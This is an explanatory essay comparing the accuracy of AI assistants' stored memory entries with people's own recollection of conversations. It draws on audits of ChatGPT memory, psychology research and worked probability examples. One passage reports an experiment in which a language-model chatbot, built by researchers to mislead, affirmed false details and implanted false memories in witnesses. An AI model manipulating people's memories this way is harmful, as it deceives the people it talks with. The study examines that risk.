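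A highly rated entry can still become outdated. The note about the job interview was a fair paraphrase when it was written, but it was out of date once the interview was over. According to Dash and colleagues, OpenAI instructs ChatGPT not to store short-lived facts, so this entry arguably shouldn't have existed. The Schopenhauer entry has a similar problem because it records one question as an ongoing interest.

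About 185 entries were weakly supported or unsupported, almost three for each user who had any entries. Some of these will be true, for the reasons above. The paper doesn't report how they were distributed among users, so a few users may have had most of them.

Some entries kept their qualifiers, such as one recording that a user "has been feeling lonely at times, despite having friends and family". The words "at times" are easy to drop, but without them the note would describe a much lonelier person. GPT-4o found a reference to the user's state of mind in 52 percent of the entries. Most of these recorded wishes or preferences, but 14 percent of these, or roughly 150 entries, recorded an emotion, which is more likely to pass than a wish or preference.

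### The 84 percent figure

The paper's abstract reports that 84 percent of the memories are "directly grounded in user context". This sounds like a count of accurate entries, but it is an average of word overlap. For each entry, the researchers calculated

overlap = words of the entry that appear in the user's text ÷ all words of the entry

The result depends heavily on how much text they compared the entry with:

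| Text compared with the entry | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| The message that triggered it | 47% |
| That message and the user's earlier messages in the same conversation | 63% |
| The same, plus earlier memory entries from that conversation | 70% |
| The user's full history, including memory entries from past conversations | 84% |

The rise from 47 to 63 percent is good evidence that entries draw on more than one message. The later increases are harder to interpret because the comparison text also includes ChatGPT's own notes. Many entries begin with "User", which people rarely call themselves, so adding older entries produces a match on that word whatever else the new entry says. A longer comparison text is also more likely to contain common words such as "is" and "for". Dash and colleagues suggest that older memories may influence newer ones, which is possible, but the overlap would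 rise even if they had no influence.

Word overlap also can't detect a missing condition. Suppose a user writes, "I can work late on Tuesdays if my mother looks after the children," and the assistant stores "User can work late on Tuesdays." Five of the entry's six words come from her message, an overlap of 83 percent. If an older entry also contains "User", the overlap is 100 percent. But the entry omits the condition, and an assistant that relied on it might schedule her for a late meeting when her mother is away.

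A better note could score much lower. "User depends on family babysitting for Tuesday overtime" keeps the condition, but only one of its eight words, "on", appears in her message.

The researchers also compared the meaning of the entries and the users' text using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent texts so that software can calculate how similar they are. The average similarity was at least 0.51 whichever text they used, where 1 is a perfect match. Paraphrases can score high on this measure, but two sentences that differ only by an "if" clause usually do too.

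GPT-4o's ratings are the best evidence in the paper that most memory entries were faithful. The ratings depended on how much context GPT-4o saw, but most of the support for the entries came from what users had written rather than from ChatGPT's own notes. The average rating was 3.4 out of 5 when GPT-4o saw only the triggering message and 4.11 when it also saw the user's earlier messages from the conversation. Adding older memory entries from that conversation left the average at 4.11, and the full history raised it to 4.25.

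GPT-4o might still have missed entries that dropped a condition the user had stated. Its instructions were to check whether the user's messages supported the entry, and they defined a paraphrase as something that "rephrases or condenses" what the user said. It was not told to check whether the entry had left out anything that limited the claim. In experiments by Ramnath and colleagues, even newer models were barely better than chance at detecting when a summary had changed a remark's meaning.

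### Details that never reached the memory

Dash and colleagues checked the memory entries ChatGPT wrote but didn't examine what it left out. The conversations in which ChatGPT saved something contained 22,971 user messages, about 9 percent of which triggered an entry. Many of the rest must have been unimportant, but the study doesn't show how many contained something the user would have wanted ChatGPT to remember.

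Another of its experiments gives a rough idea of how much more ChatGPT could have stored. To study privacy risks, the researchers trained open models to imitate ChatGPT's extraction and had them write a memory for every message. To measure how much each set of memories added to the other, they matched each memory in one set with the most similar memory in the other, averaged the similarities and subtracted the average from 1. The open models' memories scored about 0.46 against ChatGPT's, while ChatGPT's scored about 0.1 against theirs. ChatGPT had therefore left out a good deal that a less selective system would have saved. The score measures only novelty, though, so some of the extra memories may have been trivial or wrong.

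Zaman and Hoque argue that ChatGPT turns passing symptoms into permanent traits and removes words that show when something happened. One of their examples is an entry saying the user "experiences a persistent dry cough" and a low fever in the evenings. Without a date, this could still read as a current illness a year later.

The paper supports the claim with examples but doesn't count how often it happened. Its other figures suggest that ChatGPT was less likely to store symptoms than other health information. Active symptoms were the main disclosure in 16 percent of the conversations that mentioned the user's health, but in only 4.3 percent of the memory entries that did. These figures don't show whether ChatGPT kept the dates of the symptoms it stored.

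ChatGPT sometimes preserved details that a summary might lose. Garimella found an entry listing six medicines, five of them with a dose or strength, and another containing the username and password for a student's database. A third recorded a user's belief that they "may have" a personality disorder, so the hedge apparently survived. Garimella was looking for sensitive information, so these entries are poor evidence of what a typical one contains. But they show that ChatGPT's older memory could store exact values and hedges, and that the losses in experiments weren't inevitable.

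Garimella also had GPT-5 label whether each entry was stated or inferred, and whether a user's entries contradicted one another, but the post gives no results for either. It reports that 5.8 percent of entries contained identifying information about someone else, such as a spouse's employer or a child's age. Those entries would be a good place to look for facts ChatGPT attached to the wrong person.

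None of these audits counted how often stored memories dropped conditions. Chen and colleagues came closest when they ran invented conversations through the personal assistants Hermes and OpenJarvis and then examined the assistants' memories. When a proposal applied only within certain limits, OpenJarvis kept the limits in 4 to 11 percent of the proposals it stored. After the user changed a value, Hermes still held the old one in 27 to 47 percent of cases. These assistants use their own memory software, so the rates may be very different for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

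### ChatGPT and Coze in August 2024

Researchers can more easily detect an omission when they know in advance what the assistant should remember. Wu and colleagues had this advantage in August 2024, when they tested two commercial products, ChatGPT and ByteDance's Coze, on part of LongMemEval. The results are now mainly of historical interest because OpenAI has rebuilt ChatGPT's memory and both products have newer models.

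Neither product offered an API for its memory feature, so five people typed the conversations into the websites. They chose 97 questions and gave the assistant three to six earlier chats for each, about a tenth of the usual length. They then asked the question in a new chat, judged the answer and cleared the memory before the next question. For comparison, GPT-4o answered with the full text of the earlier chats in its prompt.

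| System | Model | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the full text | GPT-4o | 91.8% |
| ChatGPT with memory | GPT-4o | 57.7% |
| ChatGPT with memory | GPT-4o mini | 71.1% |
| Coze with memory | GPT-4o | 33.0% |
| Coze with memory | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 24.7% |

GPT-4o could answer nearly all the questions from the original text, so the large gap came from the memory. Coze often didn't record facts that the user mentioned indirectly. ChatGPT usually recorded a fact correctly soon after the user mentioned it, but often changed it later while compressing its memory. A user could therefore have checked an entry on the first day, found it accurate, and still received a wrong answer a few chats later.

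Wu and colleagues found that questions requiring facts from several chats were particularly hard for ChatGPT, which answered 44 percent of them correctly with GPT-4o and 65 percent with GPT-4o mini. They don't report how often ChatGPT altered a fact or which kinds of detail it changed.

Surprisingly, the smaller model did better. The overall difference was 13 questions out of 97, so chance may explain part of it. The result fits later experiments by An and by Garg and colleagues, in which stronger models didn't reliably write more useful notes.

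The test left out questions that depended on the dates of the chats, because the researchers couldn't spend months talking to the products. It also left out questions about what the assistant had said, because neither product remembered that. The short histories probably made the task easier than real use, in which a memory has to cover hundreds of chats.

### OpenAI's own tests

When OpenAI introduced its new memory system in June 2026, it said that saved memories tend to go stale and "eventually become incorrect or irrelevant". It listed staleness and correctness among its reasons for the rebuild, but didn't say how many entries were wrong.

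OpenAI describes three goals that it uses to evaluate memory:

- **Carrying context forward.** A user who has discussed her camera before should get advice about compatible equipment without describing it again.
- **Following preferences.** A vegetarian who asks for meal suggestions should get vegetarian ones.
- **Staying current.** If a user was planning a birthday party for "next Saturday", the assistant should know when Saturday has passed.

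All three tests score ChatGPT's answers, so they can miss a distorted note that still leads to a good answer. Suppose a user says, "I'm vegetarian, except when my grandmother cooks," and ChatGPT stores "User is vegetarian". A request for meal suggestions would get a vegetarian answer and pass the test. The missing exception would matter only for a question that involved the grandmother's cooking, such as which of her recipes the user should request for a birthday.

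The new design still failed about one time in six on factual recall, and outsiders can't tell from the tests how many of those failures began with a missing or distorted note.

Keeping memories current addresses a weakness in the donated entries, which can go out of date. An updated memory could replace "preparing for a job interview" once the interview was over.

### What users report

Interviews can reveal errors that automated checks miss, because only the user knows what she meant. They can't provide an error rate, since the groups interviewed are small and people mostly remember what annoyed them.

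In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China, mostly students, about ChatGPT's memory. One said ChatGPT might "remember things incorrectly" and that their earlier questions about combustion had turned up in answers about unrelated coursework. Another objected to how it summarized and thought users should edit the memory themselves, with "no need for the LLM to refine". Others wanted ChatGPT to tell them which memory it had replaced, or to ask before accepting an update.

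Some of these complaints were probably not about stored memories. One user was frustrated that the model kept changing code to fit his first requirement, but starting again in a new environment solved the problem, which suggests the old requirement was in the same chat. Several participants believed that memory existed only within a single conversation, and one had turned the feature on but never opened the page for managing it. Such users can notice a bad answer without knowing that an inaccurate stored memory caused it.

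In *AI Never Forgets*, Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 ChatGPT users, who generally saw its memory as more detailed and accurate than a person's. Yet most were unpleasantly surprised when they learned what it had stored about them. Their surprise suggests that many had believed the memory was accurate without checking the entries, though it doesn't mean the entries were wrong.

A correct memory can also cause problems when the assistant applies it too widely. In *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), an interview study of AI companion users, one participant described a role-play in which the characters were in mortal danger. The companion remembered that the user was afraid of thunder and abandoned the scene to offer comfort. Participants also objected when companions returned to experiences that the users considered resolved. The paper doesn't estimate how common these problems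 are.

Users have begun to complain about ChatGPT's new summary. *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, argues that an automatic summary can't preserve "precise details, exceptions, priorities, or user intent" as reliably as the old list. This is one person's opinion, and it's plausible for entries that the user dictated, but the audits found that ChatGPT had written nearly all of the old list without being asked, too.

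### The newer summaries

No published outside study seems to have compared ChatGPT's rebuilt memory, Claude's topics or Gemini's new summary with the conversations behind them. We therefore don't know what share of the statements in these memories users would reject, how often the statements lose a condition or hedge, or whether the memories still alter facts that were correct at first. For ChatGPT, it is also unclear how closely the summary users can read matches the fuller memory the model uses.

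The data the earlier audits relied on may no longer be available. Zaman and Hoque report that by September 2026 the new summary had replaced the list of entries as the default, and that, as far as they could tell, the current export didn't include the memory entries. They also found no comparable memory data in exports from Claude or Gemini.

Even with the text, a memory summary would be harder to audit than the entries Dash and colleagues studied. Each of those entries followed a particular message, whereas one sentence in a summary may combine remarks from many chats. If the model has since rewritten the sentence, the earlier version may be gone, and an auditor then couldn't tell whether an error was there from the beginning.

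Researchers could avoid much of this difficulty by repeating the 2024 test with new accounts and scripted remarks. They could type in remarks with known conditions, hedges and dates, then read the resulting summary after a few days. Because they would know everything the "user" had said, they could count omissions as well as false statements. The same script would work with Claude and Gemini, which both show users their stored items. The test would still be slow, and people writing from a script may express their doubts more neatly than they do in their own chats.

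## What people remember of their own conversations

A user who doubts an entry in her assistant's memory will usually compare it with what she remembers saying. Psychologists have studied how well people remember their own conversations by recording them and testing the participants afterwards. Most of these were spoken conversations between people, so the results apply only roughly to typed chats with an assistant.

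### Verbatim and gist traces

According to fuzzy-trace theory, which psychologists Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna developed, people form a verbatim trace and a gist trace of an experience at the same time. *External and internal influences yield similar memory effects* uses a bank robbery as an example. A witness's verbatim trace might include that the robber's jacket was red, while her gist trace records that someone robbed a bank. Verbatim traces fade faster, so people rely more on gist as time passes.

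People remember the wording of a remark and its meaning independently. Memory software writes its notes from the transcript, but a person doesn't have to store the words before summarizing them, so she can forget the wording and still know what the remark meant.

*Linear Spatial–Numeric Associations Aid Memory for Single Numbers* describes a farmer with 5 sheep, 11 cows and 3 dogs. People soon forget the exact numbers, which belong to the verbatim trace, but remember for longer that he has more cows than dogs. Similarly, a user who once told her assistant that her rent was €1,140 may later remember only that it was a little over a thousand.

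### Memory for wording

In 1967 the psychologist Jacqueline Sachs published an experiment in which 96 people listened to 24 recorded passages. After each passage they heard one test sentence and had to say whether it was identical to a sentence in the passage or changed. Some changes altered the meaning, such as turning "He sent a letter about it to Galileo" into "Galileo sent him a letter about it". Others altered only the form, as in "He sent Galileo a letter about it".

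When the test sentence came immediately after the original, people noticed every kind of change. After another 80 syllables, only a few sentences, they did little better than chance on changes of form but still noticed most changes of meaning. Sachs concluded that people remember the form of a sentence only until they have understood its meaning.

A missing "only if" changes the meaning, so people should notice it more easily than a paraphrase that keeps the meaning. But Sachs tested her listeners within about a minute, and a user may first read a memory entry months after the chat.

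Later experiments found that some wording lasts much longer. Keenan, MacWhinney and Mayhew (1977), in *Pragmatics in memory*, studied a real discussion over lunch. They distinguished remarks by their interactional content, meaning how much a remark conveyed about the speaker's intentions, beliefs and attitude toward the listener. Participants had excellent memory for the wording and meaning of remarks high in this content. They had no memory for the wording of remarks low in it, and remembered less of their meaning.

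Bruck, Ceci and Francoeur (1999) report in *The Accuracy of Mothers' Memories of Conversations With Their Preschool Children* that people remembered the jokes, insults and figures of speech from the lunch best. They also describe an experiment by Kintsch and Bates in which students could tell a lecturer's actual sentences from paraphrases two and five days later, and were best at recognizing jokes and asides.

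Gurevich, Johnson and Goldberg (2010), in *Incidental verbatim memory for language*, challenged the view that people remember exact wording only in special cases. In their experiments, people reliably recognized the wording of ordinary language even though nobody had warned them of a test.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as remembering. Recognizing a sentence is easier than producing it, and *How We Remember Conversation* (Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin, 2018) concludes that people store many details of wording that they can retrieve only with a very precise cue. A user who couldn't repeat her remark about the Lisbon job might still recognize it in a transcript. A memory entry is a much poorer cue because it doesn't contain her words.

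### How much people recall

Researchers measure recall by dividing a conversation into idea units, the smallest pieces that carry information or feeling, and counting how many appear in a participant's account. In the experiments that Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin review, people recalled between 0 and 20 percent of the idea units after delays of minutes to weeks.

One of these experiments, by Stafford and Daly in 1984, tested 128 people five minutes after a seven-minute unstructured conversation. On average they recalled the gist of 10 percent of the idea units, with individual scores ranging from 0 to 40 percent. In another, by Ross and Sicoly, people recalled 6 percent of their own statements and 3 percent of their partner's after three or four days.

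Stafford, Burggraf and Sharkey (1987) found that participants recalled about 10 percent of a conversation immediately afterwards and 4 percent a month later. Participants remembered more of their partner's remarks than their own. Most studies find the opposite, which would help chat users, since the remarks they need to recall are their own.

*Remembering conversation in group settings* reports higher figures. After a short delay, speakers recalled 30 percent of the idea units, the people they addressed recalled 23 percent, and overhearers recalled 12 percent.

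These percentages understate how well people can check a note against their memory. The researchers counted every idea unit, however trivial, and usually gave people no reminder of what was said. Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin point out that people are more likely to recall a remark when given a specific cue, such as a question about it. Reading a memory entry would have some of this effect, although a cue can also lead people to accept something plausible that nobody said.

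What people recall without help is mostly right. In the group study, 81 percent of the idea units in people's accounts were accurate, 15 percent were commentary or went beyond what anyone had said, and only 4 percent were wrong. In another experiment, the error rate was 7 percent. But in Ross and Sicoly's experiment, only 56 percent of the statements that people attributed to their partner were accurate. Many of the errors were things they had read before the conversation or inferred during it.

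It isn't clear whether accuracy falls with time. Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin think it generally doesn't, because people leave out details they are no longer sure of. But Stafford, Burggraf and Sharkey found that after a month people made more inferences and were less accurate.

Two people can also remember the same conversation very differently. In *Memcons*, pairs of people talked and tried to recall the conversation a week later. Both partners recalled the same detail in only 4.7 percent of cases. In each pair, the person who had written an account shortly after the conversation later recalled more than their partner, but was no more accurate.

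Brown-Schmidt, who worked on the experiment, says in Vanderbilt University's *Brown-Schmidt’s study shows benefits, limits of contemporaneous notetaking on memory for conversation* (2023) that the benefit comes from practice, because trying to recall something makes it easier to recall again. If that is right, users don't get this benefit when an assistant writes the note for them, since they haven't had to recall anything.

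### John Dean and the White House tapes

The best-known comparison of someone's memory with a recording comes from the Watergate scandal. John Dean, President Richard Nixon's counsel, had helped conceal the White House's part in a 1972 break-in at the Democratic Party's offices. In June 1973 he gave a Senate committee a 245-page statement that described dozens of meetings in such detail that some writers called him "the human tape recorder". The committee later discovered that Nixon had secretly recorded the conversations in his office.

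Neisser (1981), in *John Dean’s Memory*, compared Dean's testimony with the transcripts of two of these meetings. The table shows some of the differences:

| Dean's testimony | The transcript |
|---|---|
| On 15 September 1972, Nixon began by asking him to sit down and praising his work | Nixon did neither at the start, and praised him only later |
| Dean warned Nixon that the matter might start to unravel | Dean said that "nothing is going to come crashing down" |
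| Nixon said the former FBI director J. Edgar Hoover had told him about the bugging of his 1968 campaign | Nixon mentioned the bugging, but Dean brought up the former director |
| On 13 March 1973, Nixon said "A million dollars is no problem" about paying blackmailers | Nixon made several similar remarks, but on 21 March |
| On 21 March, Dean said that a cancer on the presidency would kill the President if nobody removed it | Dean spoke of a growing cancer but not of its killing the President |

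Dean had told the senators that he could recall the gist of a conversation even if he couldn't repeat the words, but he recalled neither for the start of the September meeting. Neisser writes that hardly a word of Dean's account of it was true and that counting idea units would give a score close to zero. Many of the errors made Dean seem more important or more farsighted than he had been.

Dean's account of the first hour on 21 March was much better. He had prepared a report for Nixon, delivered it largely as planned and probably gone over it many times since. Nixon's chief of staff, Robert Haldeman, then joined them for about another 45 minutes, and Dean forgot nearly all of that discussion or assigned it to another day.

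Yet Dean was right about the larger facts. There was a cover-up, Nixon knew about it, and he was willing to pay for silence. Neisser argues that Dean remembered what many meetings had in common and presented it as the content of particular ones. He calls such memories "repisodic", because what feels like one episode stands for a repeated series.

The gist of one conversation may fade or blend with others, even if a person keeps the gist of a whole series, so fuzzy-trace theory should not be taken to mean that people remember the gist of every conversation. A user who has mentioned her diet in twenty chats will remember having told the assistant about it, though perhaps not in which chat. She may forget having mentioned a condition that came up only once, while she was asking about something else, because no repetition reinforced the memory.

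Dean is a single case, and an unusual one because he was ambitious and the stakes were enormous. Neisser guesses that reconstruction played a larger part than usual in Dean's testimony. The two meetings were also a small fraction of what Dean described.

Hard questioning didn't reveal the errors. Senator Howard Baker repeatedly asked for Nixon's exact language, and Dean at first avoided the question or said he couldn't recall. He eventually agreed that a compliment Nixon hadn't given him was "close to the exact language". He also insisted that he had used the word "contained", which isn't in the transcript.

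According to the NSW Bar Association's *Conversational evidence*, an Australian judge drew on fuzzy-trace theory and concluded that a witness who remembers only the gist of a conversation should give it in reported speech rather than in quotation marks, so that the testimony is no more precise than the memory.

### Remembering what merely fits

Gist can also produce memories of things that never happened. In a standard experiment, people study a list of related words, such as "note, sound, piano, sing, radio, band", and are later tested on words that include "music", which fits the theme but wasn't on the list. *Short-Term Phantom Recollection in 8–10-Year-Olds and Young Adults* cites an experiment in which people mistook such words for ones they had studied 81 percent of the time. People also report vividly remembering the unlisted word about as often as the listed ones.

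*Representation of shared surface information and false memory* explains such errors using fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people store the gist of a list separately from its exact words. "Music" feels familiar because it matches the gist. A person who still remembers the individual words can reject it, but once those memories fade, she has less evidence against that feeling.

These lists are designed to cause errors, and few conversations repeat one theme as often. But a user who has asked for dozens of meat-free recipes might come to believe she told the assistant that she was vegetarian. If the assistant has made the same inference and stored "User is vegetarian", the entry will look right to her, and her own memory won't help her catch the error.

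### Recalling past attitudes

People have particular trouble remembering what they used to think. The psychologist Michael Ross argued in 1989 that they reconstruct an earlier attitude by starting from their present one and asking whether they have had any reason to change. Most people expect their attitudes to be fairly stable, so they tend to recall their past views as closer to their present ones than they were. Someone who expects to have changed, for example after a self-improvement course, can instead exaggerate the difference.

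Dean's supposed warning shows a similar effect of present knowledge on memory. By June 1973 he knew that the cover-up had failed, and he remembered having predicted that it would, although he had actually told Nixon that all was well.

This can affect how people remember their own hedges. Suppose the nurse who wrote "I might leave nursing" in January has resigned by June. She may now remember that she had already made up her mind in January, so "User wants to leave nursing" will seem accurate to her. Her memory and the software would both have dropped the "might", though for different reasons.

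The bias is less of a problem when the assistant needs to know what the user thinks today, because a user who misremembers in June what she thought in January can still know her current views.

### Who said what

People may remember an idea but not where it came from. According to the source monitoring framework, they infer a memory's origin from its qualities. A memory full of sights and sounds seems like something that happened, while one that consists mostly of thoughts seems like something they imagined. People misjudge the origin when these qualities are misleading.

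Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin report that people often forget the source of a statement before they forget the statement itself. They then infer the source from their expectations, for instance by attributing a remark about the law to a lawyer rather than a doctor. Confusion about the source may be worst when a person could easily anticipate what her partner was about to say. This is a concern for users of chat assistants, which often finish a thought the user has begun.

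People also forget how a remark came about. Bruck and colleagues found that mothers did not remember well who had said what in a conversation with their children, or how they had elicited information from the child. Even notes made at the time can lose this context. In another study, experienced investigators took supposedly verbatim notes of interviews with children. The notes omitted 25 percent of the relevant details the children gave and 57 percent of the investigators' own utterances. A reader often couldn't tell whether a child had volunteered a detail or been asked about it.

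*The AI Memory Gap* (2025) tests this kind of confusion directly. Participants worked on ideas and elaborated on them, sometimes with an AI and sometimes without, and later had to say which was which. They recognized about 86 percent of the ideas and elaborations, but were much worse at identifying the source. A statistical model separated real memory of the source from guesses:

| For items that people recognized | Ideas | Elaborations |
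|---|---|---|
| Remembered the source | 39% | 62% |
| Guessed that AI was involved when they didn't remember | 43% | 60% |

We can estimate from these figures how often people would mistake an AI's idea for their own. They forget the source 61 percent of the time, and when they do, they guess that no AI was involved 57 percent of the time. Multiplying the two gives about 35 percent of the AI's ideas that they recognize. The same calculation gives about 15 percent for elaborations. Both estimates assume that people remember the source equally well whether or not they used AI.

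People guessed "AI" more often for elaborations, perhaps because they expect an assistant to supply the detail. A memory entry is more like an idea than an elaboration. If an assistant suggests audiobooks read by their authors and then records this as the user's preference, the user may later remember the idea as her own and leave the entry uncorrected.

### When a chatbot's wording changes the memory

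An assistant can also influence what a person remembers. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) describes an experiment in which people watched a video of a robbery and then answered questions about it. Some of the questions contained false details, such as the robbers arriving by car. In one condition, a chatbot based on a language model asked the questions and responded to the answers. If a person accepted the false detail, it might reply, "Your answer is correct." It also gave misleading replies to people who expressed uncertainty.

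The language-model chatbot produced false memories in 36.4 percent of responses, nearly three times as many as in the control group. The rate was 21.6 percent for a written survey with misleading questions and 26.8 percent for a chatbot with a fixed script. A week later, the language-model chatbot's rate was almost unchanged at 36.8 percent, while the survey's had risen to 29.2 percent, which narrowed the gap between them from 14.8 to 7.6 percentage points.

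The researchers designed this chatbot to mislead, and the questions were about a stranger's crime rather than the person's own remarks. The experiment didn't test whether a user would misremember her own plans after an assistant repeated a distorted note about them. She should be harder to mislead about her plans, because she knows much more about them than a witness knows about a robbery. But the note could still affect her memory of what she typed on a particular day, which she has much less reason to retain.

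Even an accurate reminder can distort memory if it is selective. Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin cite research on conversations about the attacks of 11 September 2001, in which discussing some parts of the event made the unmentioned parts harder to recall. Similarly, an assistant that often mentions a user's job in Lisbon but never her condition about Fridays could make the condition harder for her to recall.

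### Intent, context and exact details

A user's gist memory includes things she never typed. If she wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", she may remember whether she wanted the music for herself or for a friend's party, but a complete transcript contains only the request. She may also know that she was joking or exploring an idea she didn't believe in, or that one of her conditions mattered far more than the others.

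An inaccurate quotation can convey a speaker's intent better than an accurate one. Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin give the example of a listener who hears "Can you pass the salt?" and remembers "Please pass the salt". The remembered words are wrong, but they express the request more directly.

Access to the exact words can also mislead readers. Siegel, Zehr and colleagues (2018), in *The Verbatim Access Effect*, studied remarks that imply more than they state, as "Some of the guests were friendly" implies that others weren't. When they asked people to recall such a remark word for word, one-third had forgotten it, and most of these people gave its implied meaning instead. People who could see the original words were less likely to accept the implied meaning. Siegel and colleagues argue that looking back at the text biases readers toward a literal interpretation.

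A transcript of speech also loses tone of voice and gestures. A typed chat has neither, so its transcript is a more complete record of the exchange. It still doesn't record the user's situation when she wrote, unless she described it.

Gist memory is least useful for figures, dates and exact words. Dean remembered the million dollars, which Nixon had mentioned repeatedly, but got the date wrong by eight days. The nurse will probably remember that her patience had a limit, but not whether she wrote "by spring" or "by May".

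A user may know a figure without remembering the conversation, because she can read the dose of her medicine on the packet or look up her rent in the lease. But if she told the assistant the wrong dose, she can't learn from the packet what she typed.

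## When the stored record deserves less weight than the user's memory

Suppose the nurse who wrote "I might leave nursing if the night shifts don't change by spring" finds the entry "User has decided to leave nursing" in her assistant's memory in June. She tells the assistant that this is wrong. She could mean that she never wrote it, that she hadn't made up her mind at the time, or that she has since decided to stay. How much weight the entry deserves relative to her correction depends on which she means.

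### Three disputes

If a user disputes the wording of a remark in the stored record, the transcript shows what she typed that day. Without a transcript, her memory is poor evidence of the wording, because people soon forget the wording of most of what they say. The stored entry is also poor evidence if a model reworded the remark instead of quoting it.

The stored entry is least reliable, relative to the user's memory, in disputes over what she meant, such as how firm a plan was or whether she was only venting. Extraction can drop the hedges and conditions that separate a plan from a passing thought, and she may remember her state of mind after she has forgotten her words.

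Even an exact record of someone's words can mislead about their meaning or situation. Police officers in England and Wales ask victims of domestic abuse a standard set of risk questions. During the fieldwork for *The ‘officer effect’ in risk assessment for domestic abuse*, a researcher saw an officer record "no" for injury, stalking and controlling or jealous behavior. The victim had given those answers, but other things she said in the interview suggested they were wrong.

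When the dispute is about what is true of the user today, the user's word should carry more weight. If the nurse says in June that she is staying, that nearly settles it, because she is describing her current plans rather than recalling old ones. The January entry could describe January perfectly and still be wrong about June. OpenAI is working on this problem. According to Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory*, ChatGPT's score for staying accurate over time rose from 52.2 percent in 2025 to 75.1 percent in 2026 in OpenAI's internal tests.

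The user has less authority over facts that don't depend on her, such as the dose of a medicine or the end date of a lease. Both she and the entry can be wrong about these, so the assistant should rely on a document instead. It should also consider how much harm a mistake could do. If a user denies an allergy that the assistant has on record, it should mention the entry before recommending a medicine, even if she is probably right.

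| Dispute | Memory entry | Transcript | User's memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| What words did she use? | Weak, unless it quotes her | Settles it | Weak, except for striking phrases |
| What did she mean? | Fair on the subject, weak on firmness and conditions | Strong on what she wrote, no help with what she left out | Often the best evidence, but can drift toward her present view |
| What is true now? | Weak if old | Weak if old | Nearly decisive on her own plans, less so on outside facts |

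The correction also depends on why the nurse disputes the entry. If she never wrote that she had decided, the assistant should replace the entry. If she has changed her mind, the old entry may be worth keeping with a date, because it explains why she asked about other careers in February.

### The nurse's remark in numbers

The dispute over meaning is about whether the user had decided to leave or was only considering it. To weigh the stored entry against her recollection, we need to know how likely each would be in either case.

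Suppose the software writes "decided" for 95 percent of users who have decided and 60 percent of those who are only considering. The entry favors "decided" by only 0.95 to 0.6, or about 1.6 to 1. Suppose also that 80 percent of people who were only considering such a step later remember it that way, and 25 percent of people who had decided also remember only considering it. The user's memory of only considering it favors "considering" by 0.8 to 0.25, or 3.2 to 1.

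If the two possibilities were equally likely to begin with, the odds that she was only considering are

1 × (0.6 ÷ 0.95) × (0.8 ÷ 0.25) ≈ 2

which is a probability of about 67 percent. Counting people gives the same result:

| | Had decided | Only considering |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 100 | 100 |
| The entry reads "decided" | 95 | 60 |
| The nurse also remembers only considering | 24 | 48 |

Of the 72 nurses in the last row, 48 were only considering it.

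These probabilities are illustrative. Kwon found that extraction often made tentative remarks firmer, but tested too few remarks to give a reliable rate. I know of no study that measures how well people remember how firm a plan was when they typed it to an assistant.

The result depends heavily on how often the software writes "decided" for users who were only considering. If it did so for fewer than about 30 percent of them, instead of 60 percent, the entry would outweigh her recollection. The result also depends on the starting odds. If four out of five nurses who write such things are only considering it, the probability that she was too rises from 67 to 89 percent.

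An entry that keeps a hedge deserves much more weight than one without, because software that tends to drop hedges rarely adds one. Suppose the same software always writes either "decided" or "considering". It then writes "considering" for 40 percent of the users who are considering and for 5 percent of those who have decided, so an entry with that word favors "considering" by 8 to 1. If the nurse now remembered having decided, her recollection would favor "decided" by only 0.75 to 0.2, or 3.75 to 1, so the entry would still be the stronger evidence.

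A probability of 67 percent also isn't enough to act on when a mistake would matter. If the nurse asks for help with a letter to her manager, the assistant can ask whether she wants to resign or to request different shifts.

### An exact date

Suppose instead that the nurse typed the date her contract ends. The entry reads 14 March, but she remembers typing 21 March.

If she typed the 14th, the software would probably have copied it correctly, say 95 percent of the time. If she typed the 21st, it would have had to change the date to the 14th by mistake, say 1 percent of the time. The entry therefore favors the 14th by 95 to 1. Her memory for dates is less reliable. She might remember the 21st 40 percent of the time if she had typed it and 10 percent of the time if she had typed the 14th, which favors the 21st by 4 to 1. Starting from even odds, the probability that she typed the 14th is about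 96 percent.

A stored entry deserves more weight on a date than on a plan. A date can be miscopied in many different ways, so any particular wrong date is unlikely, but mistakes about a plan nearly all turn a possibility into a decision.

The advantage disappears if the software had to calculate the date. Suppose she wrote "a week on Friday", and the software records such dates a week too early one time in five. The entry then favors the 14th as the date she meant by only 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1, and her memory exactly offsets it.

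### Evidence that isn't independent

Multiplying the two ratios is valid only if the entry didn't influence the user's memory. A user who opens her assistant's memory page usually reads the entry first and thinks about it afterward.

If she agrees with the entry after reading it, her agreement is weaker evidence than an independent recollection. If she hadn't yet read the entry, her recollection that she had decided would favor "decided" by 3.75 to 1. Suppose that after reading it, 90 percent of people who had decided agree, but so do 50 percent of those who were only considering. Her agreement then favors "decided" by only 1.8 to 1. Combined with the entry, her agreement gives a probability of 74 percent, whereas treating it as independent would give 86 percent. If everyone accepted whatever the entry contained, her agreement would add nothing, and the probability would stay at 61 percent,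 the figure from the entry alone.

A user's disagreement with a stored entry can be stronger evidence after they have read the entry than before. On the same assumptions, 50 percent of users who were only considering would reject the entry, versus 10 percent of those who had decided, a ratio of 5 to 1.

Police forces face this problem with body-worn cameras. *Law and (rec)order* describes the case for having officers give an account before they watch the footage, which a minority of forces require. An officer who watches first may take details from the video rather than from memory, so the statement no longer shows what the officer perceived at the time. An assistant could likewise ask the nurse, "How settled were your plans in January?" before showing its note.

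Several entries can also come from one remark. Suppose the memory contains "User has decided to leave nursing", "User is planning a career change" and "User will resign in spring". If each entry were independent evidence favoring "decided" by 1.6 to 1, the three together would favor it by about 4 to 1 and outweigh the user's recollection. But if a model wrote all three from one sentence, a single misreading could explain them all, so together they are only slightly stronger evidence than one entry.

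Kfir and Kfir build this caution into their proposed memory system, where repeating a hint doesn't count as confirmation and several copies of an outdated fact can't override a newer one that the conversations support. Entries from separate chats are better evidence if the user raised the subject afresh each time. They still aren't fully independent if the same software wrote them, because it may make the same mistake every time.

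### Notes compared with recordings

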